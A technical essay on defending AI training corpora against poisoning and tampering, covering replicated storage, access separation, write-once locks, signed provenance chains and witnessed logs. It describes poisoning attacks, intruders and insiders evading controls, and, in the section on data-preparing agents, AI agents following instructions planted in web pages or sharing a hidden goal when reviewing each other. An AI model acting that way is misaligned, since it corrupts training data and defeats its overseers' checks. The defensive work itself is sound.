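If an insider prepares the auditor's copy of the data, the auditor may receive a clean corpus while the training job reads a poisoned one. The auditor should therefore copy the data directly from the storage that the job uses, and the job should check each shard against the root of the auditor's copy. Company staff should not be able to change or delete anything in the auditor's storage.

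The auditor could also make a mistake, suffer a break-in or have a dishonest employee. If the developer and the auditor both sign the root when the auditor receives the data, either can later check the other's copy against it. The developer should also keep its own copies in case the auditor loses the data.

### More copies for a thief to steal

Keeping three copies makes undetected tampering less likely but theft more likely, because a thief needs only one copy. In the earlier example, the attacker had to alter at least two of the three copies to get a bad majority, which had a 0.7% chance of happening. If each copy has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one is 14%.

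For this reason, the research organisation RAND advises developers to keep copies of their model weights on a limited number of tightly controlled systems. Anyone who steals the weights gets a finished model that may have been very expensive to train. The case for limiting copies is weaker for a web corpus, since most of the text is already public and tens of terabytes take a long time to steal. Still, a thief could see from the corpus which pages passed the developer's filters, and Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filtering methods secret.

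A developer can resolve much of the conflict by keeping several copies of the web corpus, fewer of its private post-training data and the fewest of the weights, while giving the hashes of all three to many people. Nobody can learn anything useful about the contents of a 17-gigabyte shard from its hash. Publishing one hash per document would be riskier, because an outsider could hash a known web page and check whether it was in the corpus.

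Encryption lets someone store a private copy without being able to read it. But Maniatis and colleagues observe that, for archives, encryption replaces the problem of protecting the content with the problem of protecting the key. If all the copies use one key and the developer loses it, every copy becomes useless. An insider who can destroy the key can also make an auditor's encrypted copy useless as evidence.

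Secret sharing reduces both risks. It divides the key into, for example, five parts, any three of which are enough to reconstruct it. An insider with one or two parts can't read the data, and can't make it unrecoverable by destroying them. Ordinary erasure coding is not a substitute, because its pieces can contain readable stretches of the original file.

LOCKSS deals with theft more simply. A library sends a replacement only to one that has previously shown, by voting correctly, that it had the same content. A thief therefore can't use the repair system to obtain a journal for the first time. A developer could similarly allow its storage sites to send replacement shards only to sites it has already approved to hold them.

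### What the extra copies cost

Storing another copy of a finished text corpus is cheap compared with training a large model on it. The figures in the table are based on an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte per month and an assumed network connection of 10 gigabits per second running at full speed.

| Data | Size | Storage per extra copy, per year | Time to transfer one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
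| HPLT 3.0, finished corpus | 50 TB | $12,000 | 11 hours |
| OpenEuroLLM master collection, July 2025 | 110 TB | $26,400 | 24 hours |
| Raw web archives behind HPLT 3.0 | 7.2 PB | $1.7 million | 67 days |

Even two decades ago, the price of disks was not much of an obstacle to keeping extra copies of a finished corpus. Baker and colleagues found consumer disks selling for 57 cents per gigabyte in June 2005, so enough to hold HPLT 3.0 would have cost about $28,500. Disks for large businesses cost 14 times as much per gigabyte and were roughly half as likely to fail within five years. Baker and colleagues concluded that an archive that didn't need high speed would do better to buy more of the cheap disks and keep the copies independent.

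Keeping the copies independent, with different hardware, software and administrators for each, means more purchasing, training and maintenance, and a small team may struggle to run three separate systems well. An auditor also has to be paid to store the data and keep it secure.

Extra copies become expensive to store when they include the raw data. A developer that uses Common Crawl's archive can save money by keeping the hashes of the files it downloaded and treating the public archive as its extra copy. If it later needs to rebuild a shard, it can download the files again and check them against those hashes. This works only while Common Crawl keeps the same files available. The developer still needs its own extra copy of anything it couldn't download again, such as pages from its own crawler or answers it paid people to write.

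## Giving each copy its own access rules

Copies that share the same accounts, keys and administrators belong to one administrative domain. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account in that domain can alter all of them, so they protect against this intruder no better than a single copy would. In the earlier example with three copies, this kind of common-cause failure made up most of the remaining risk.

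### Code Spaces and UniSuper

Code Spaces, which stored source code for programmers, managed all its data and backups from one Amazon control panel. *Code Spaces Destroyed by Cyber Attack* (Goldman, 2014) describes how an unidentified attacker flooded the company's servers with traffic on 17 June 2014, got into the control panel and demanded a large fee. When staff changed the passwords, the attacker used spare logins created in advance and began deleting data. The company closed after losing most of its data, machine configurations and backups, including those it called offsite, within 12 hours.

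The attacker didn't have the private keys needed to log in to the company's machines, but anyone with access to the control panel could delete the machines and their disks without logging in to them. A month later, Howard Marks argued in Network Computing that copies in several regions don't count as offsite if one console controls them, and that the right to delete backups should belong to a separate account.

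UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost its systems in May 2024 without being attacked. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google's operators left one parameter blank when they set up the fund's private cloud in early 2023. The setup tool therefore assigned a one-year term, and the system deleted the private cloud when the term ended. Nobody received a warning, because Google sent warnings only for deletions that customers requested. Members couldn't use the fund's online services for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

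The two official accounts differ on what survived. UniSuper (2024) said in a joint statement with Google that the deletion had removed duplicates in two geographies, and that backups with another provider had limited the loss. Google later mentioned only one region with two zones, and credited third-party backup software and backups in its own storage service in the same region. In both accounts, the deletion removed the duplicates meant to keep the service running, but separate backups survived. Keeping a copy with another provider is a good way to protect it from such a deletion, but a separately controlled service at the same provider may also work.

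Both cases involved deletion rather than poisoning, but an account with full rights over every copy can overwrite files as easily as delete them. Recovery is harder after poisoning. UniSuper knew at once that its systems were gone and could restore the latest good backup, whereas a developer who finds poison in shard 17 must first work out which backups predate the poison.

### Attacks on backups

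Criminals who encrypt data for ransom now routinely attack backups, because a victim who can restore the data has less reason to pay. *From Risk to Resilience* (2025), a survey of 1,300 organisations by Veeam, which sells backup software, found that attackers had targeted the backups of 89% and, on average, had altered or deleted 34% of the backup repositories. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that ransomware groups also attacked login systems and the tools that manage virtual machines, either of which can give an attacker control of many systems at once.

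Backups still often work. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 66% of surveyed victims whose data attackers had encrypted used backups to recover it, up from 54% a year earlier. These figures don't measure the risk of poisoning, but they show that intruders can often reach backups.

In 2025, a group known as Storm-0501 showed how much data an attacker can destroy through one account. Wiz's *Storm-0501 deploys cloud based ransomware* describes how the group gained global administrator rights at a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, then made itself owner of the customer's subscriptions, which Azure uses to divide resources and billing. It deleted snapshots, storage accounts and backup containers, and removed some of the locks meant to prevent deletion. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that when the group couldn't delete data, it encrypted the data with new keys and then deleted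 the keys.

Putting each copy in its own subscription would not have helped this customer, because one account controlled every subscription. To find such an account, a developer has to trace which accounts control each copy, and which accounts control those. At Amazon, for example, an organisation's management account can close the other accounts in the organisation and, by default, take administrator rights in any account it created. Whoever runs the company's email may be able to reset the passwords of accounts at several providers. Kutscher recommends keeping backups outside the company's Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage logins.

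### Two classic models of integrity

Kenneth Biba's 1977 paper *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* proposed rules for keeping unreliable information out of important files. His strict model gives every program and file an integrity level. A program at level *p* may write to a file at level *f* only if *p* ≥ *f*, and may read the file only if *f* ≥ *p*. If crawled pages have level 1 and the canonical copy has level 3, a level 1 crawler can't write to the canonical copy. A level 3 program can't read the crawled pages either, since it might then write their contents to the canonical copy.

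Under those rules no web text could enter the canonical copy, so a developer needs a trusted step that raises the integrity level of data. Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trusted file it has read. This version suits AI agents because web pages can contain hidden instructions to them. An agent that has read a web page should lose the right to write to the canonical copy.

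David Clark and David Wilson drew on bookkeeping for *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their model, users can change protected data only by running approved procedures, and the system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data. The person who approves a procedure may not run it, so one dishonest employee can't both design a fraud and carry it out. A separate procedure checks that the data is still valid, as a hash check does for a corpus.

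Clark and Wilson require a procedure that either turns untrusted input into valid data or rejects it. A data filter does this for a training corpus, though far less reliably than a bookkeeping check.

### A design with three copies

Suppose a developer keeps a working copy in its main cloud account and a canonical copy in an account outside that organisation, while an outside auditor keeps a third copy at another provider. Each copy has its own logins, encryption keys and administrators. The canonical and auditor's copies use write-once storage, which prevents files from being changed or deleted for a set period.

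| Role | Working copy | Canonical copy | Auditor's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Read, add, change, delete | Read | No access |
| Training job | Read | No access | No access |
| AI coding agent | Read; add to its own scratch folder | No access | No access |
| Deployment tool | Read | Read, add | No access |
| Storage administrator, working copy | Read, add, change, delete | No access | No access |
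| Storage administrator, canonical copy | No access | Read; delete after the lock ends, with a second approval | No access |
| Auditor | Read | Read | Read, add; delete after the lock ends, with a second approval |

OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a security non-profit, recommends a similar division, with separate areas for data engineering and training. It notes that application engineers may need to read training data but not change it.

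When Ana's team finishes a new version in the working copy, Ana signs its manifest. Carla, from the security team, checks the changes since the last version and adds her signature. The deployment tool then copies the version into the canonical account. The auditor fetches the data from the working copy, which the training job will read, and signs the manifest only if every file matches it. The training job accepts a shard only if its hash appears in the manifest signed by all three. Carla's team controls the program that checks this and the list of trusted public keys.

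Suppose an intruder steals Ana's password and poisons shard 17 in the working copy. The training job rejects the shard, and the developer loses some time while an engineer restores it from the canonical copy. The attack would do more damage if the intruder changed the shard before Ana signed the manifest, because all three copies would then contain the poison. Carla might notice an unexplained change, but she can't read millions of new documents to find 250 bad ones.

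Passwords and other secrets that expire quickly give an intruder less time to use them. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who found stored secrets, used them to copy files from a victim's cloud storage, and tried to insert code that would steal future secrets from the victim's code repositories. Expired secrets and other controls stopped most of the attempts to insert code.

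A rogue administrator is harder to contain, because administrators can usually change the permissions in their own domain, and they might also have a financial motive. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) reports that the Medusa ransomware gang had turned to bribing insiders to reach a company far larger than its usual victims. An administrator of the canonical copy could grant themselves the right to add a poisoned shard, but couldn't remove the locked original or forge the three signatures. Somebody else should manage the copy's encryption key, so that the administrator can't delete the key. Amazon's key service waits 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key, which gives the key's manager time to cancel the deletion.

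The administrator might also try to erase the evidence. Google Cloud (2026) found that all major ransomware gangs were deleting logs as well as backups in late 2025. Each domain should therefore send its logs to the auditor as it writes them.

If an intruder takes over the deployment tool, they can add files to the canonical copy but can't change the old ones or push anything to the auditor. The training job will reject the new files. But many companies use one tool to install software and set permissions everywhere. If that tool can also update the training machines, the intruder can remove the hash check. If it sets the permissions in all three accounts, the accounts aren't separate. The developer needs a different tool, under different control, for the checking program.

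### What write-once storage guarantees

Amazon's write-once feature, S3 Object Lock, protects a specific version of a file. Anyone with write permission can still upload a new file under the same name, and a program that requests "shard 17" will then receive the new one. An ordinary delete request adds a marker that hides the file but doesn't destroy the locked version. The lock therefore preserves the clean shard, but a training job also needs the version number or a trusted hash to ensure that it reads that shard.

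Object Lock has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete a locked version or shorten its lock. In compliance mode, no user can do either, not even the account's root user, who otherwise has full power. The one exception Amazon documents is that closing the account deletes the data, so the right to close the account matters as much as the lock. Amazon also offers a legal hold, which lasts until someone with the right permission removes it.

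Google's equivalent, Bucket Lock, sets a minimum age that every file in a storage bucket must reach before anyone can delete or replace it. Once an administrator locks the policy, nobody can remove or shorten it, though an administrator can lengthen it. Google also blocks deletion of the project that contains the bucket, but someone with the right permission can lift that block.

On Azure, administrators can shorten or remove a retention policy until they lock it. After that, they can only lengthen it, and at most five times if it covers a whole container. The policies Storm-0501 removed were therefore presumably unlocked.

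Cohesity's *REDLab research report* describes tests of ransomware against the company's own backup product. None of the ransomware altered an immutable snapshot, but a backup job could finish and report success even when the backup contained the ransomware, just as a locked shard can contain poisoned data.

A lock, like a snapshot, has to last longer than an intruder stays hidden. Kutscher reports that the median time before detection was 14 days across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations and 122 days in espionage cases. Intruders using one kind of malware stayed for nearly 400 days.

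Very long locks make mistakes expensive. At the storage price used earlier, accidentally locking the raw web archives behind HPLT 3.0 for ten years would commit the developer to about $17 million in fees. It is better to use a short lock and have a program renew it every week. If the auditor runs that program and gets an alert when a renewal fails, an intruder can't just wait for the lock to expire. Azure's limit of five extensions would rule out weekly renewal for policies on whole containers.

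### Two-person authorisation and emergency access

With two-person authorisation, a change takes effect only when two different people approve it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for changes to datasets and to the filters that produce them. Multi-factor login instead asks one person for two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a phone. Sophos found that 97% of victims whose attackers got in with stolen credentials had multi-factor login somewhere in their systems. The hacking group Storm-0501 registered its own login method, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

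Cloud providers offer two-person approval for some actions but not for every write. In Azure Backup, an administrator who wants to switch off certain protections needs permission on a separate object called a Resource Guard. Microsoft advises customers to give the guard to a different person, preferably in a different tenant (a separate directory of accounts). If both people's accounts are in one tenant, a global administrator can take over the guard. The feature protects backup vaults, so it wouldn't stop Ana from overwriting an ordinary file.

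The signatures from Ana and Carla fill this gap without help from the cloud provider. An administrator who bypasses the approval process can write a file but can't sign for Carla. This works only if Ana and Carla keep separate keys and Carla checks independently. If Ana prepares the summary that Carla reads, someone who controls Ana's machine can leave the poisoned documents out of it.

Developers also need emergency access for when the usual login system fails. Microsoft advises its customers to keep at least two emergency accounts with global administrator rights, which creates more accounts with the power that Storm-0501 obtained. A developer can limit the danger by giving those accounts no access to the canonical copy. That copy can have its own read-only emergency account, since staff only need to read it in most emergencies. Two people could each hold half of the password, and every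 use could alert the auditor. Amazon similarly lets a team of approvers give a new account access to an isolated backup vault if the original account becomes unusable.

If a shard fails its check at 3 a.m., an engineer should be able to restore it without waking Carla, because a shard that matches the current signed manifest contains only data she has already approved.

### Executives who can override the rules

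A chief executive may be able to order both Ana and Carla to sign. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders may also influence internal reviews, and cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a precedent for misconduct at that level. A two-person rule assumes the second person is free to refuse, which isn't true if both signers depend on the same manager for their jobs.

The signers should therefore report to different executives, and the auditor should report to the board or another outside body. The auditor's contract should require the auditor to keep its copy for a fixed period after being dismissed. Otherwise, an executive could end the contract and have the evidence destroyed.

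Access rules can't always prevent a determined executive from interfering, but they can make the interference easier to prove. The executive could still have a model trained outside the approved system, on data that the auditor never sees. They could also order a poisoned version of the dataset through the proper channels, but then the auditor's copy would preserve the poisoned documents and the signatures would show who had approved them.

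### AI agents that prepare data

AI agents often work with the permissions of the engineer who started them. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart argues that developers should treat AI systems inside a data centre as a new kind of insider threat. Even an agent with no hidden goal can do damage by making a mistake or following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page.

In the table, the agent can read the working copy but can write only to a scratch folder. It can still help build the corpus by writing the program that processes the data. A person can review a 200-line filter far more thoroughly than the billions of documents it outputs. A separate service then runs the approved program on the raw data. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, another machine can repeat the run and compare the hashes of the outputs.

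This won't catch everything, because a reviewer may miss a subtle flaw in the filter, and a program that calls an AI model may give slightly different output each time. Text that the agent writes itself, such as synthetic training examples, has no raw version to process again, so it should go through the same checks as data from an outside vendor.

If agents produce code faster than people can review it, a developer may want to let a second agent approve the work. Two copies of one model are a poor substitute for two people, because they may share a hidden goal or follow the same planted instruction. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees use models from different developers to check one another's work. Different models would be less likely to fail together, although they may have learned from some of the same web pages.

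### Slower work

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these measures greatly reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. Dividing knowledge of the filters so that no insider understands them all could also make the filters worse, and it would concentrate power among the few people who still know the whole system.

For a web corpus the delay is small, because under the three-copy design engineers can change the working copy freely and need approval only to release a version. Post-training data changes more often. If a team adds 20 batches a day and each takes ten minutes to check, Carla will spend more than three hours a day on approvals, and she may soon start approving batches without checking them. The team could combine each day's batches into one release and have a program flag unusual changes, such as new sources or deleted refusals. Experiments could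 use unapproved data, as long as nobody releases the resulting models or uses them to generate training data.

### Deleting data from storage that forbids deletion

A developer may have to delete data that it has locked. Under EU data protection law, people can in many cases require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay, though there are exceptions, including some for research. The organisation normally has a month to tell them what it has done. Merely possessing a copy of an illegal image can be a crime.

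In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of five billion image links, included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. Anyone who had downloaded the images could have had illegal files in every backup. If those backups were in compliance mode, their owner could have deleted the files before the lock expired only by closing the account.

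Short, renewable locks reduce this problem. With a 30-day lock, the auditor can stop renewing the lock on an affected shard and delete it within 30 days. This may be quick enough for a personal data request but not for illegal images. Governance mode allows immediate deletion, but somebody must have the power to bypass the lock. A developer could limit that power to an account that needs two people to open it.

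Alternatively, a developer can encrypt each shard with its own key. To remove one document from shard 17, the developer writes a new shard without it, then destroys the old shard's key. The locked file remains, but nobody can read it. Whether the law counts this as deletion depends on the country and the material, so a developer would need legal advice before relying on it. Intruders could also destroy locked data by deleting its key, as Storm-0501 tried to do. A waiting period before key deletion protects against this but also delays lawful deletions.

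The manifests can have much longer locks than the text, since file names and shard hashes needn't reveal personal information. If the developer also has a Merkle tree with a leaf for each document, it can delete a document and keep only its hash, and an auditor can still check the remaining documents against the original root. To stop outsiders from confirming a guess at the deleted text, the developer should add a random value to each document before hashing it, and destroy that value along with the document.

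A deletion must be made in all three copies, but the design lets nobody delete from all three. The developer can instead send a signed deletion order to each copy's administrator, who checks it and carries it out separately. An attacker might forge such an order to erase evidence or to remove the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Each administrator should therefore confirm the order with the legal team through a known contact, and record the hash of every deleted document, the reason for the deletion and the names of the people who approved it.

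## Provenance records and how they expose tampering

Ana and Carla's signatures protect a corpus only once it is finished. Before that, filtering, deduplication and tokenising all change the hashes, so an intruder who edits a shard between two steps can hide the edit among the legitimate changes. A provenance record exposes such an edit by linking the hash of each step's input to the hash of its output.

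### What a record holds

Software companies already keep similar records for their programs. SLSA, an industry specification for securing software supply chains, defines a format that lists what a process produced, the settings it used, the address and hash of each input, the system that ran it, and the start and finish times. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a comparable list for training runs, adding the sampling policy, code and library versions, random seeds and hardware type.

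A record for training data also needs the original source, the capture time and the people who approved the step. A filtering service might write this one for shard 17, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Filter web text |
| Source | Common Crawl, captured 9–22 March |
| Input | Raw shard 17, hash 7c1e |
| Code | Filter program, version a41f |
| Settings | List of blocked sites, hash 0d92; random seed 311 |
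| Generating model | None |
| Output | Filtered shard 17, hash 5be0 |
| Time | 3 April, 13:00 to 14:10 |
| Approved by | Ana, Carla |
| Signature | Filtering service's key |

The list of blocked sites has its own hash because anyone who edits the list can change the output without changing the program. If a model scores the pages, the record also needs a hash of that model's weights.

When a model has written the data, the record should identify the model, its instructions and the prompts, since the text may not reveal a hidden preference. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed its record format to show where photographs and videos came from, and later extended it to datasets and models. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* provides a label for model-written data and allows the data's record to include the prompt and a link to the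 model's own record.

The developer needs to know who gave each human rating and under which instructions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes LIFEDATA, a system that stores each version of a dataset with the annotation work and information about the annotators.

### Following the chain from step to step

An auditor starts by verifying each signature and checking that the signer was authorized to sign that kind of record. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) tested nine ways of getting an AI system released with misleading or missing test results. A checker that looked for little more than valid signatures stopped three of them. It accepted a result that a team had signed for its own work and one that described an older dataset. A checker that also checked the signer, the date, the intended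 use and the hashes stopped eight.

The auditor then compares hashes. The input hash in each record should equal the output hash in the one before. Suppose an intruder edits shard 17 after the filter has finished with it and before the tokeniser reads it. The auditor finds these records:

| Step | Time | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 9–22 March | Web pages | 7c1e |
| Filter | 3 April, 13:00 to 14:10 | 7c1e | 5be0 |
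| Tokenise | 5 April, from 09:00 | e93a | 41d7 |
| Train | From 20 April | 41d7 | Model |

All four signatures are valid, and every service recorded its own work accurately. But the filter wrote a file with the hash 5be0 and the tokeniser read one with the hash e93a, so somebody changed the shard in the 43 hours between those two steps. The auditor can look up who wrote to that folder during that time. Rerunning the filter on the raw shard would recreate the original filtered version, and comparing it with the changed one would reveal the added documents.

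The broken link doesn't show that anyone meant harm, since an engineer may have repaired a garbled file by hand and forgotten to record it. To find out what happened, the auditor has to read the changed documents and talk to the people who had access.

It is better to find the break before training starts. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system in which each step calls a verification service to check its input before running. The service checks the signatures and hashes, then the evidence that the previous step ran as expected, then the data's history as far back as the user's rules require. With such a check, the tokeniser would have rejected shard 17 on 5 April.

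An intruder who knows about the chain might forge a record for an extra "clean-up" step that turns 5be0 into e93a, so that every hash matches. The in-toto framework, which many software projects use to record their supply chains, guards against this. As Spoczynski and colleagues explain, a pipeline's owner can specify the steps, their order and who may carry out each one. The auditor would reject the clean-up step because it isn't in the plan, even if the intruder had signed it with a stolen key.

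### Running a sample of steps again

Comparing hashes can't reveal an edit made during a processing step. An intruder who controls the filtering machine can have it read the clean raw shard, add 250 poisoned documents and record the correct hash of the result. To detect this, the auditor uses a different machine to run the recorded version of the filter on the raw shard, then compares the output's hash with the recorded one.

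As with sampled hash checks, a small sample will probably miss a few altered shards, but a machine that poisons every shard would fail the first test. But if an insider has put a flaw in the filter's code, the second run will reproduce it exactly, so the hashes will match.

Some steps are hard to repeat. Deduplication compares documents across the whole corpus, so an auditor can't rerun it on just one shard. Repeating a step that makes random choices requires the original seed. Tan and colleagues propose recording the seeds in hashed form, but the auditor would need the seeds themselves.

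Incomplete records are a more common obstacle. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that keeps a list of each step's inputs and runs the step again only when something on the list changes. For 54% of the steps that started with a Python program, the list left out at least one of the project's own code files that the program used. They also replayed 38,083 past changes to these projects. In 3.3% of those changes, DVC would have kept an old result even though unlisted code or settings had changed.

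One of the projects belonged to the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, which uses it to value homes. In January 2024 a programmer changed one line in the script that measures how fair the valuations are. The script wasn't on the list of inputs, so DVC would have kept the old measurements. The office added its scripts to the lists that August, and the researchers found no further cases in the next 141 changes.

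A provenance record with the same kind of omission could pass every check. If the record for shard 17 left out the list of blocked sites, an intruder could edit that list without the record showing the change. An auditor who repeated the step with the original list would get a different output, but repeating the step might not be possible. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to rerun 40 suspect steps, only three gave a usable comparison. Most of the others failed because of missing files, missing software or errors in the code, and four produced different outputs when run twice on the same version.

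When the researchers' software automatically added every imported code file to the lists, the share of changes with an outdated result fell from 3.3% to 0.4%. This remedy should also work for large AI developers, although public projects are not a fair sample of what they do. Repeating steps helped much less. A simulation that repeated 10% of the reused steps and corrected each omission it found reduced the number of affected changes by only 22%. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla therefore advise treating any discrepancy as a sign that the lists are generally unreliable.

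### Data with no history, or a false one

Some data will have no records. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that allows, blocks or quarantines each item before training. Items with too little evidence stay in quarantine until a person has examined them. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested how often this would delay harmless data. It could happen very often with a web corpus, since many older datasets have only a short written description.

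NSA suggests filling in missing provenance details from reference data and trusted third parties. The developer should mark such records as reconstructed. Otherwise, an intruder could add an undocumented shard, and staff filling in the missing details could unknowingly give it a record that looks original.

The first record in a chain is the hardest to check, because there is no earlier data to compare it with. Suppose a vendor signs a record stating that people wrote 5,000 answers, when a model wrote them. The signature is genuine and the hashes match, but the statement is false. The developer's engineers may then repeat it in good faith in every later record. Similarly, a page's history can be accurate even if the page was already poisoned when the crawler visited.

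*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) warns that "trusted" data in its own record-keeping system is not necessarily secure, because the system relies on honest data providers and signing authorities. A false record is still of some use to an investigator because it identifies who made the claim. If a vendor's statement turns out to be untrue, the developer can find everything else that vendor signed.

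### Append-only logs and outside witnesses

If the records are in an ordinary database, an administrator who also has the tokeniser's signing key can replace e93a with 5be0 and repair the broken link. The NSA therefore recommends a signed, append-only provenance database, so that no single party can change the data's history unnoticed.

The best-known example of such a log is Certificate Transparency, which protects websites. A certificate tells a browser which public key belongs to a site, and many organisations can issue one for any site. In 2011, intruders at one of them, DigiNotar, issued false certificates for Google and others. Google engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates, and the major browsers now reject most certificates that lack proof that they were submitted to a log.

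Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root together with the number of entries. Anyone can ask for an inclusion proof that a particular entry is in the tree. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose a provenance log has four records and an auditor saves its root, h1234. The log then grows to eight records. To prove that the first four are unchanged, the operator sends the auditor h5678, the combined hash of the new records. The auditor joins h1234 and h5678, hashes the result and compares it with the new root. If the operator had altered record 3, the two would not match. This kind of proof, called a consistency proof, needs only about 20 hashes for a log of a million records.

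Consistency proofs protect an auditor who sees the same log as everyone else. But a dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing the auditor one that records the clean shard and the training team one that records the altered shard. Each log only adds entries and never changes old ones, so every consistency proof passes. The auditor and the training team will discover the deception only if they compare the root hashes of their logs.

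Witnesses are independent organisations that make that comparison routinely. Each witness keeps a record of the last root it signed, asks for a consistency proof whenever the log grows, and signs the new root only if the proof is correct, so an honest witness will not sign two conflicting histories. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The required number of signatures has to allow for dishonest witnesses. With three witnesses and two required signatures, one dishonest witness can defeat the system by signing two conflicting roots while each honest witness signs a different one. With four witnesses and three required signatures, two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both, which can't happen if only one is dishonest. In general, if *n* witnesses include up to *f* dishonest ones, the required number of signatures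 *t* must satisfy 2*t* − *n* > *f*.

The witnesses handle only roots and proofs, so the developer can keep the records private. The log should still hold hashes instead of text, because nobody can delete an entry. If a developer runs its own log, the witnesses need to be outside the company, because a senior insider might control both the log and any internal witness.

Somebody also has to check the log for false records. If the training job accepts only logged records, a thief who signs a false record with Ana's key must add it to the log, where Ana can find it. A program that compares the log with her own list of signed records would alert her within minutes. Website owners use Certificate Transparency the same way to find certificates they never requested.

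Proposals for AI differ in how much they depend on the log's operator being honest. Spoczynski and colleagues built their log on Rekor, a public log for software signatures, and assume that its operator is honest. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), Stokes, England and Kane use a ledger that issues a receipt for each record, and users can check the receipt without querying the ledger. They point out that a ledger also preserves the order of publication, which the date in a signature can't prove.

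### What existing systems bind and measure

Several systems could supply these records. They differ mainly in how much of the process they cover, and their developers have measured very little.

| System | What it binds together | What its developers measured |
|---|---|---|
| VAMP, by Stokes and colleagues | Datasets, labels, software and models, with pointers to earlier records | Nothing specific to machine learning |
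| TAIBOM, by Safronov and colleagues | Datasets, code, settings and weights, with known software flaws | No costs or detection rates |
| in-toto statements in the SLSA format | Each step's inputs, process and outputs | General specifications, not experiments |
| Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues | Data, weights and settings, with hardware evidence of the code that ran | Under 8% extra training time |
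| Sidecar manifests, by C2PA | Data files, their division into sets, models and checkpoints | Guidance, not an experiment |
| Signed pipeline, by Dahme | Each example's label, audio and derived features | The attack, but not the cost of the defence |

VAMP adapts a system for authenticating news images and video. Most dataset formats have no room for a signed record, so VAMP can put it in a separate file, which C2PA calls a sidecar file. The record for training.csv, for example, is training.csv.man. VAMP can also hash a dataset in pieces, so that a training job can check each batch of examples as it runs. But engineers often change the batch size while tuning a model, and each size would need its own set of hashes.

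TAIBOM extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, with records that tie a model to the exact data and code that produced it. The model cards that developers publish alongside their models also describe training data, but include no way to verify the description. Safronov and colleagues have not settled how to sign petabytes of data, and suggest signing hashes of only a sample. Changes to the rest could then go undetected, and hashing even petabytes in full is practical.

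Atlas runs each step in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign evidence of which code it is running. This makes it harder for a compromised machine to add documents during filtering. The 8% figure comes from preliminary tests of fine-tuning existing models. Training spread across many machines remains future work, and the hardware evidence only partly covered GPUs, so the overhead for a large language model could be quite different.

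In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) measured an attack that signed records could stop. Dahme relabeled 48 truck recordings as "car" in a dataset of about 9,600 sound recordings, then used the dataset to train a model to identify vehicles. The 48 recordings were only 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the truck recordings used for training. The model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

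In Dahme's proposed defence, every step signs its output, and a Merkle tree has a leaf for each recording and its label. If anyone changes a label after the tree is built, the training program stops. Dahme demonstrated this but didn't measure the overhead of the checks. The defence won't detect labels that a labelling company switches before the tree is built, because the root will match the false labels.

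Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's program took about 42 microseconds to verify each signed record on a laptop. A corpus of 100,000 shards with six recorded steps per shard would have 600,000 records, which the program could verify in about 25 seconds. Hashing the data and rerunning steps would take far longer.

### Using origin to find poison

Records of origin can also help a developer find poison that was in the data from the start, because poisoned examples often come from the same source. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) group training data by origin, such as the sensor or user account that supplied it. They train one model on all the data and another without one group. If the second model does better on trusted examples, they discard the group and go on to the next.

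A single bad example may have too small an effect to notice, but a group of them is easier to detect. Testing groups also requires far fewer training runs than testing each example separately. The method assumes that attackers control only some of the sources and can't forge the origin of their data.

In one experiment, 12 simulated devices supplied data for a simple two-class model, and two of them sent only poisoned data. Without a defence, the poisoned data reduced accuracy by about 20%. The defence began to help once it had 120 trusted examples, and with 280 the model did almost as well as one trained only on clean data.

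The defence could also reduce accuracy. When each device supplied 50 examples and 10% of the devices were compromised, it lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%, presumably because it discarded uncompromised devices. With 30% compromised, it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 73.0%, still well below the 92.6% that clean data alone would have given.

The team addressed this problem a year later in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018). They measured how much accuracy normally changes when they add or remove a group of honest data, then discarded a group only if its effect was unusually large.

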